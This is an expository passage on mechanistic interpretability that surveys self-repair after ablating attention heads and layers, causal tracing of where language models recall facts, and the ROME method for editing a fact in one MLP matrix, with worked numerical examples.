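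In most layers, the total effect of a deletion was smaller than its direct effect, even though a deletion could also break later components that relied on the missing output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

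Late MLPs also helped compensate. In the intact model, many of them lowered the score of the token the model was about to choose, but they lowered it less after an attention layer promoting that token was removed. This weaker suppression and the Hydra effect look the same in the final score, but only the Hydra effect involves a component adding more support for the answer.

The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Compensation was partial at every layer past the thirteenth. The paper's figure of 92% for layer 23 of 32 is a share of statistical variance, not the share of the logit restored. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less.

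In 2022 Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three "name mover" attention heads copy the right name to the last token. Wang and colleagues also found eight backup name movers, which do more of this copying when the main heads are removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups contribute. Removing all three main heads reduced the margin between "Mary" and "John" only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This drop was about half the increase in the backups' direct contribution, probably because other components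 responded in turn.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that, on more general text, some backup heads copy names even in the intact model. They seem able to do the same job as the main heads, and do less of it on this task because the main heads come first. The word "backup" is therefore probably misleading, since it suggests that these heads are active only when other heads fail.

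### Repair on ordinary text

The prompts in the name task all follow a few templates, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore tested single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens from the Pile, a large training corpus. They used resample ablation on several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. They often looked at the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest.

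Many heads in the later layers got some repair, but the amount varied too much to be summarized by a single rate such as 70%. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the direct effect on another, in which case the model did better without the head. Some heads showed no clear relation between direct and total effect.

Some repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no later attention head or MLP to respond. The cause was normalization. Before the final vector reaches the unembedding, the model divides it by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, because the outputs of different components tend to point partly the same way. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

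change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose that the logit of "Seattle" is 6.0, of which one head contributes 2.0, and that removing the head shrinks the stream's norm from 10 to 8. Every remaining contribution grows by a factor of 10/8 = 1.25. The other components contributed 4.0 before and now contribute 5.0, so the logit falls by 1.0 instead of 2.0. Rescaling makes up half of the loss without any remaining component changing its output.

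Actual changes in scale are often much smaller, but they can still matter when the head's contribution is small compared with the logit. If the logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.2, removing the head leaves 14.8, which a scale factor of 1.02 raises to about 15.1, above the original logit. This is one way repair can exceed the head's original contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization can make up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average, though they describe this as a rough indication. The ablation method matters, since for one head in Pythia-160M the normalization scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

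Normalization is also limited as a form of repair, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number can't change their order. If removing a head puts "Portland" above the original answer, "Seattle", rescaling can restore the logit for "Seattle" but will leave "Portland" above it (apart from small effects of constant terms).

The second mechanism involves particular MLP neurons. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the score of "Seattle", and a later neuron that reacts to this addition subtracts 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, the repair is 0.7, although the neuron only stopped subtracting.

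A few neurons often compensated for much of the effect lost when an attention head was removed. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated most varied from text to text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

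### Why networks repair themselves

It isn't obvious why a model would learn to cope with losing a head, since it never loses one in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which switches off parts of the network during training, but this can't be the general explanation because the Chinchilla model also compensates and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component, so a model that tolerates this would learn better, but they didn't test the idea.

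Rushing and Nanda suggest that repair is a by-product of iterative inference, the gradual refinement of a guess discussed in the previous section. If many heads can do the same job, and each does it only when it still needs doing, a later head will do it whenever an earlier one is missing. In support, they added heads' own outputs to their inputs, as if the job were already done, and found that some heads then contributed less. But they also note that the network doesn't seem to repair the loss of some kinds of head, such as those that continue a repeated sequence.

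More recent work supports a simpler view, in which later components behave the same way before and after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the difference in score between the right and wrong verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons' signal along a scale λ instead of just deleting the neurons. The signal is normal at λ = 1, takes the value it would have for the opposite statement at λ = −1, and is halfway between the two at λ = 0.

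This design can distinguish a switch from a steady response. A component that switches on after a failure would contribute a constant amount until the signal got weak, and then jump. A component that always reacts in proportion to the signal would follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here E is the later component's contribution to the right verdict, and own and γ are constants. If own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 when the signal is normal and +0.2 when it is halfway. An experimenter who tested only these two points would see the component switch from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and might well call it a backup, even though it followed the same formula throughout.

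Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 neurons and other directions in the weights that the main neurons could influence. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the two points in between reasonably well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the name task on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

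The high proportion of negative slopes may not be typical, because the search covered only directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The straight line also fits well only within the signal's natural range. Still, it is consistent with Gong and colleagues' measurements, even though they call the backup heads dormant. Those heads already contributed 0.57 logits before the main heads were removed, so they were active at a lower level.

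Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. Much of the difference probably comes from the interventions, since removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for one from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

If later layers are always reacting to earlier ones, the reaction should be visible without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine between the two vectors was about −0.2, which means that the second cancels a fifth of the first if they have equal length.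 Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

Patrawala and colleagues also report that the strength of a layer's correction depends on the output of the layer before. Deleting a layer would then weaken the correction as well, making the damage smaller than the direct effect suggests. But this can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern and its heads still get repaired.

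The models learned this correction during training. In public training snapshots of OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, visible after 21%, and stronger later. Further training can also change how much a network compensates for the loss of a single head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports, as a preliminary result, that compensation for one of GPT-2's name-moving heads increased steadily as the model trained on the name task, until an abrupt change.

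### Does repair shrink in larger models?

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divides the repair in the name task into three parts. The first comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name the model is already predicting. This suppression weakens when the heads that retrieve the name are removed. The second part is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the third is normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalization.

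They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after similar damage. The table shows how much the margin between the two names shrank, in logits. A negative number means the margin grew. "Freezing" a head here means holding it at its normal output.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backup heads frozen | Loss, backup and suppression heads frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
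| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired slightly more than all of the damage, mostly through weaker suppression. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired about a third, partly because its suppression heads were subtracting much less to begin with, so weakening them could recover less. Its backup heads still helped, since freezing them raised the loss by 0.30 logits. With both groups frozen, the loss was larger than the missing heads' direct contribution, which suggests that other components had relied on those heads.

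The same trend appeared when the experimenters damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights at low precision, as people do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not smoothly.

If this trend held generally, ablation would identify important components more reliably in large models than in small ones. However, all of these results come from one task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss on factual prompts, while Pythia 6.9B restored about a third on the name task. The two studies also ablated different things, so the gap may have little to do with size.

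### What a harmless deletion can mean

When a model still gives the right answer without component A, there are at least three possible explanations. A may have contributed little, another component B may duplicate what A does, or B may change its output when A is removed. An invented example shows how to tell these apart. The numbers are the right answer's margin over its closest rival, so the model is right when the number is positive.

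| Situation | Intact | A removed | A removed, all else frozen | A and B removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A contributes nothing, nor does B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A and B each always contribute 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A contributes 2.0, and B adds 1.4 if A is missing | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In all three situations the model still answers correctly after losing A, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. If other components compensate by responding to the loss of A, the model fails when they are frozen and A is removed. Removing A and B together shows whether B duplicates A. Measuring the margin also helps, because a constant duplicate keeps the answer correct but the score still drops visibly.

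It is hard to know which B to remove. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a completely idle backup from an irrelevant component. Their method removes the known main heads, then measures how much more each remaining head matters than before. It scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the method was detecting a response to the loss of the main heads in particular, not to damage in general.

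The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The method's rankings agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Most of the layer-deletion experiments don't control for other layers changing in response to the deletion. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness of middle layers to redundancy between many shallow subnetworks, but they didn't freeze the other layers, so such a response could also explain their results. Sun and colleagues' experiment with copied layers rules out exact duplicates, though two different layers could still supply the same fact. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a response seems unlikely because later layers barely changed when one was missing. The simplest explanation there is that each layer makes a small adjustment that the prediction usually doesn't need.

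The distinction also matters for storage. If B duplicates a fact, the weights hold it twice, and erasing it requires removing both copies. If B only responds, it may be reading information that neither component stores. For example, the backup name movers copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, so removing any number of name movers leaves the name in the residual stream at its original token.

### Models with several residual streams

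Hyper-connections give a model several residual streams, which could also hold duplicates. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, using the constrained mixing that Xie and colleagues proposed. At each layer they set two streams to zero, measured how much the predictions changed, and then restored one of the two.

With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage and restoring stream 2 undid 75%, so these streams seem largely redundant. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%. The similarity of the streams' activations didn't predict this difference.

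We should expect some redundancy in this design, because each layer writes to all the streams and the mixing spreads information between them. But duplicate streams are different from self-repair, in which a layer responds to damage. Peng and colleagues didn't remove heads or layers, so it is still unknown whether hyper-connections make self-repair stronger or weaker. Their model was also too weak for most tests of factual recall, since it answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly.

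## Patching activations to trace where a fact is recalled

Activation patching can test whether restoring one activation is enough to bring back an answer that the model has lost. Restoring it can be enough even if other activations carry the same information. Removing a component instead tests whether the model can answer without it, and a model with duplicates or self-repair may still answer when any single part is removed.

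### Three runs of one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the version of patching that most later work on facts builds on. The model processes the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" as usual, and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the noised run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can still tell that the sentence asks for a city, but not which landmark it is about.
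3. In the restoration run, the subject is noisy again, but at one layer and token position the experimenter overwrites the activation with the saved one. The later layers then compute normally from there.

The measurement is the change in the probability of the right answer, o:

tracing effect = P(o | noised subject, activation restored) − P(o | noised subject)

Dividing by the total loss, P(o | clean) − P(o | noised subject), gives the fraction that the restoration recovers.

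For the Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues report that the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 in the clean run to 0.001 in the noised run, a loss of 0.922. Suppose restoring an activation raises the probability to 0.600 (an invented number). The tracing effect is then 0.599, or 65% of the loss. Repeating the restoration for every layer and token gives a grid of effects, which researchers usually draw as a heat map.

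### The last token of the subject

Part of any such grid is predictable. Restoring the residual stream at the prompt's last token, after the last layer, always recovers everything, because the model reads its prediction from that vector. But Meng and colleagues also found strong effects much earlier, at the last token of the subject. (In the Space Needle prompt this is "le", since the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two.)

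"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traces 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream to its noise-free value at layer 15, at the last subject token, recovered 8.7 percentage points, just under half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

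Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs at that token process the information or merely pass it along. They restored the stream at one layer, as before, but fixed the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noised run. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. So the clean name has little effect on the output until the middle MLPs have processed it, and after that the MLPs at that token contribute little. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such transition.

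From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle MLPs store facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the recalled information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

However, tracing only establishes a causal location. As with the swap of "spider" for "ant", restoring a stream vector doesn't show which layers wrote the information in it. Restoring an MLP's output is more specific, but that MLP may only translate what an earlier one wrote into a form that later heads can read. Finding out what the weights hold requires changing them. When Hase and colleagues did so, they found tracing almost useless for predicting which layer was best to edit.

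### Windows, noise and scale

The 6.6-point effect for MLPs comes from restoring ten layers at once. Restoring a single MLP's output usually had almost no effect, which Meng and colleagues took to mean that information accumulates over several layers. They therefore restored ten layers at a time, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. A peak at layer 17 means that restoring layers 13 to 22 together had a large effect, though perhaps restoring any one of them alone would not.

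Windows can also make an effect look more concentrated than it is, because probability isn't additive. In the Space Needle prompt, the noise lowers the log-odds of "Seattle", ln(p / (1 − p)), by 9.4. Suppose ten MLPs each account for a tenth of that:

| MLPs restored | Probability of "Seattle" |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 0.923 |

On this scale, restoring one layer seems to do nothing and restoring ten seems decisive, even though all ten contribute equally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much restoring a window of adjacent layers inflates the result in GPT-2 XL. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probabilities, as in the original experiments, restoring 3, 5 or 10 MLPs together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring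 the same layers individually. The combined effect usually exceeded the sum with logits too, so the probability scale can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that restoring neighbouring layers also keeps noisy information from flowing between them, or that the layers jointly do something none can do alone.

The window size affects where the peak appears. Near the first layer, a window of ten gets cut off, so the result for "layer 1" comes from restoring fewer layers than the result for "layer 5". Hase and colleagues found that with smaller windows the peaks moved outward, toward the first and last layers of GPT-J. With a window of five, only 74 of their 652 facts had concentrated effects, meaning that at most three other layers had at least half the effect of the strongest one. For many facts, the effect peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, far from where the average effect peaks.

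The choice to corrupt the subject with noise matters at least as much. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. On 145 pairs of prompts, noise gave peaks in the middle MLPs two to five times as high as swapping did. The peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but barely noticeable with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda worry that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, though they don't call the noise results illusory. The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small give some support for this worry. On normal prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the name they should copy. Swapping the names so that the other one became the right answer moved their attention to that name. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring an activation may therefore partly measure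 how well it gets the model out of an abnormal state.

Swapping the subject has limits too, since the replacement must have the same number of tokens and a comparable answer. It is also a narrower test. If the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the information they share, such as being a famous landmark in a European capital, stays in place, and the patch has to restore only what distinguishes Paris from Rome.

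Even the emphasis on the last subject token depends partly on the measure. With noise corruption, the summed effects at that token were 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 0.77 times when measured in logit difference. Measuring probability also hides components that work against the answer. In the noised Space Needle run, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001, so restoring even a strongly harmful component can lower it by at most 0.001.

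Meng and colleagues show that the last token of a subject's name isn't always the decisive one for recalling a fact, even though the model has processed the whole name by then. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi".

### Other wordings and other models

Rewording a prompt can change the layer that tracing identifies. The change should be small if that layer is where the model keeps the fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 XL. "The Space Needle is located in downtown" traced to layer 18, and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" to layer 14. Three wordings for the Eiffel Tower traced to layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, and the layers fall in the same broad region, but they suggest that a trace can't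 identify a single layer to edit.

In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the logit lens's top ten words at layer 2 or 3, well before the layers that the trace identified. It no longer appeared that early in a wording that put "downtown" at the start of the sentence. Benz and colleagues think the early layers had simply matched "downtown" with "Seattle" rather than recalled the fact.

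Researchers have found the same general region in several kinds of model. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

Qwen models seem to differ from GPT and Llama models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. The early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, but the early attention layers, especially around the fourth, had the largest effects in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because holding those attention layers at their noised outputs barely reduced the effect. Choe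 and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of that test, and report that setting the outputs of five layers in a row to zero confirmed the role of early attention. Attention in the early layers could be storing facts, or it could be collecting the pieces of a name at its last token so that an MLP can recognize it.

### Three stages of recall

Causal tracing finds activations that carry useful information, but not the route that information takes from the subject to the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced that route by blocking attention, the only way information can move between tokens. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J, then measured how much the answer's probability fell. They tested each model on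 about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly without any blocking.

Blocking attention to the subject's tokens reduced the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, with the drop at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does. Geva and colleagues used this and other experiments to propose that recall happens in three stages.

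Subject enrichment happens at the subject's last token, where early layers add many associations, most of them irrelevant to the question. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the decoded vector for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". One measure of enrichment is the share of the top 50 decoded words that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings. Zeroing ten early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

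In relation transfer, attention carries information from words such as "is in the city of" to the last token. The vectors at these words were already usable in very early layers. Replacing them with vectors at the same words from much lower layers did little harm, but doing the same at the subject reduced successful extraction by up to half.

In the final stage, attribute extraction, attention in the upper layers selects the association that answers the prompt. Geva and colleagues decoded what each attention and MLP sublayer wrote to the last token. The model's answer was the top word for at least one attention sublayer in 68.2% of prompts, and for at least one MLP sublayer in 31.3%. Before extraction, the answer's average rank in the decoded subject vector was about 1,000, so attention was not simply copying the top-ranked word.

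For the Space Needle, this would mean that early MLPs at the token "le" add Seattle along with much else, the last token receives the request for a city, and a later head uses that request to extract "Seattle". A fact then has causal locations at different depths and tokens. Removing any of these three steps would spoil the answer, each for a different reason.

In this account, attention heads that seem only to retrieve facts may also partly store some of them, alongside the MLPs. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, about 150 heads held such mappings, and the most frequently used ones held hundreds each. This analysis is approximate because it applied the heads' weights to plain token embeddings, while in a real run the heads receive enriched vectors.

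The evidence for enrichment is also indirect. It depends on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers, and a word that co-occurs with a subject on Wikipedia isn't necessarily a fact about it. Zeroing ten consecutive MLPs shows that they matter as a group, but not how much each one contributes.

### One neuron for one entity

Enrichment could still begin in a very specific place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, whatever the question asks about it. They chose the most consistent neuron for each of 200 well-known entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

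One neuron in layer 2 responded to Barack Obama. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of normal and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. Zero on this scale is the model's recall for an unknown name. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test, which is harsher than removing the neuron because a negative multiplier makes it write the opposite of its usual vector.

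Yona and colleagues also tested whether one neuron was enough to restore an entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector there to an average over many entities, and switched on the missing entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. They tuned the strength of the activation for each entity, which may have inflated the result.

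This is the most precise localization in this line of work, but it locates an entity rather than a fact. The neuron also responded to misspellings of Obama's name, so it probably identifies who the question is about. His birthplace and his wife's name could be stored in other layers that use its output. The causal effects were also weaker in the other six models.

### How many layers one fact needs

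In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked how many layers have to process the subject before the model can answer. They used 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection that Meng and colleagues made for editing experiments, and each model answered all of its prompts correctly.

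Their method uses two operations on the subject's tokens, while the rest of the prompt runs through every layer as usual. The lock operation takes the subject's vectors after layer l and reuses them at every later layer, as if those layers had written nothing there. The earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly is

l_attr = min l such that model(prompt, locked after l) = model(prompt)

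After this layer, the subject needs no more processing. The isolate operation tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough to complete that processing. The first chosen layer receives the subject's embedding, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. At the layers in between, the experimenters insert activations from a prompt about a different subject, so that those layers would push the model toward a wrong answer.

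For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the other subject is Bill Gates, and the two answers are "German" and "English". Locking shows that layer 9 suffices. The search then looks for the longest jump it can make from the embedding:

1. Feeding the embedding straight into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so this jump fails.
2. Feeding it into layer 4 keeps the answer "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
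3. From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8, and the search continues from there.

The search is greedy, always taking the longest jump available and never going back to try a shorter one. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal attribute-computation path, meaning that no layer can be dropped from it, though a different path could still be shorter.

To look for alternatives, they reran the search without requiring the path to end by l_attr. The table gives averages, with the embedding counted as one step.

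| | Main path, LLaMA | Main path, Qwen | Alternative, LLaMA | Alternative, Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer at which the subject suffices | 4.61 | 7.97 | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the path | 5.91 | 7.97 | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.46 | 10.4 |

Main paths nearly always had more than two steps, so one layer was rarely enough. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen's paths better than LLaMA's. In Qwen, 78.6% of main paths skipped at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in LLaMA, where the rest ran through every layer up to the end point.

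The search found a different, usually deeper path for 80.1% of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues then joined the beginning of a main path to the end of its alternative. At least one hybrid gave the right answer for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. The average number of working hybrids per prompt was 2.75 in LLaMA and 4.13 in Qwen. One sequence of layers can therefore sometimes replace another, though most prompts had no working hybrid.

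When Hochman and colleagues overwrote the subject's vector from the layer at which it "suffices" onward, the model failed in over 94% of cases, so the vector is necessary, but it often isn't enough by itself. When they supplied only that vector to the later layers and replaced everything earlier with the other subject's activations, the model still failed on 44.5% of LLaMA's main paths and 56.1% of Qwen's, so later tokens must often have read something from the subject at earlier layers as well. Half of LLaMA's main paths included at least one layer that had to pass information on to later tokens. In about 15% of all paths, this was already necessary at layer 0. This surprised Hochman and colleagues because they didn't expect the model to have computed the attribute by then.

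A second version of the search tested whether the activations from the other subject had distorted the paths. In this version, each skipped layer received the latest vector from the path itself. The lengths barely changed, with LLaMA's main paths averaging 5.88 steps instead of 5.91. But the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The number of steps seems fairly robust, but the depth of an alternative path depends a good deal on the search method.

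Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts across several layers that have to work together. This is plausible, but a path of six steps isn't evidence of six stores. They note that a layer on the path may extract knowledge from its weights, prepare the subject's vector for a later layer, or convert the result into a usable form. A single store in layer 4 would also produce a path of several steps if the layers around it recognized the name and reformatted the answer.

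The alternative paths are better evidence for duplicate storage, at least where they avoid the layers of the main path. If the model can skip a layer and still produce "German", that layer can't be the only place that holds the fact. But a path counts as an alternative if it differs from the main path at all, so the figure of about 80% doesn't mean that 80% of facts are stored in two separate places. The search also leaves the layers at later tokens untouched, and some of the knowledge could come from those layers if Geva and colleagues are right about attention heads.

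The true redundancy may well be higher than these figures. A greedy search misses paths that begin with a shorter jump, and Hochman and colleagues tried only two limits on where a path could end, so they describe their count as a lower bound. They also don't know whether an undisturbed model ever uses the alternative paths, which could be leftovers from training. If it doesn't, we learn little from these paths about how the model normally recalls that Merkel's mother tongue is German. They could still matter for unlearning, because they might survive damage to the main path.

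## Whether facts are best edited where they are traced

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. If the model stores facts there, changing the weights of those MLPs should change the facts. Meng and colleagues built an editing method on this idea and took its success as confirmation of the tracing results. Hase and colleagues then compared tracing and editing results for individual facts, and found almost no connection between where tracing located a fact and where editing it succeeded.

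### Writing one fact into one matrix

The method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single matrix W, the second weight matrix of one MLP, which turns the MLP's activations into the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues treated each row of weights as a separate memory, whereas ROME treats the whole matrix as one memory that holds many facts. The key is the vector k of all the MLP's activations at a token, and the value is the MLP's output, Wk.

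On the older view, one would edit a fact by finding its neurons and overwriting their rows. The Knowledge Neurons method does roughly that, and Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL with false facts from CounterFact. The new answer was more probable than the true one in 28.7% of cases after a Knowledge Neurons edit, only slightly more than the 22.2% without any edit, and in 100.0% of cases after an edit with ROME.

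To move the Space Needle to Portland, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key. The model reads "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the MLP's activations at the last subject token. This average is k\*.
2. It finds the value. With all weights frozen, gradient descent searches for an output vector v\* that would make the model answer "Portland" if the MLP wrote it at that token. A second term penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark remains a tower.
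3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. ROME minimizes the total squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*, which gives

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), with C = KKᵀ

The derivation assumes that W was already the best fit to the old pairs, so that WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and the requirement that Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ. The update Ŵ − W is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The keys that training stored in W are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

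Suppose there are two dimensions and C is the identity matrix. As in the toy network, an output's first coordinate is the score for "Portland" and its second is the score for "Seattle". Let W have the columns (0, 2) and (2, 0), and let the Space Needle's key k\* be (1, 0). The current output is then (0, 2), or Seattle. If v\* is (2, 0), subtracting the current output from it gives (2, −2). Since k\*ᵀk\* = 1, the edit adds (2, −2) to the first column of W and leaves the second unchanged.

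| Landmark | Key | Output before | Output after | Answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | Portland |
| Powell's Books | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | Portland |
| Pike Place Market | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (2.8, 0) | Portland |

Whether an edit changes a neighbouring fact depends on how similar the two facts' keys are in the edited layer. When an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Portland, Pike Place Market, which is in Seattle, receives 80% of the change because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.8, and the model places it in Portland too. The edit does not affect Powell's Books, which is in Portland, because its key has no overlap with the Space Needle's.

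When C is not the identity, it makes the update respond less to directions that ordinary text uses a lot. Suppose ordinary text uses the first coordinate more, so that C = diag(4, 1), and k\* is (0.8, 0.6). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.2, 0.6), so the update responds three times as strongly to the second coordinate as to the first, even though the first is larger in k\*.

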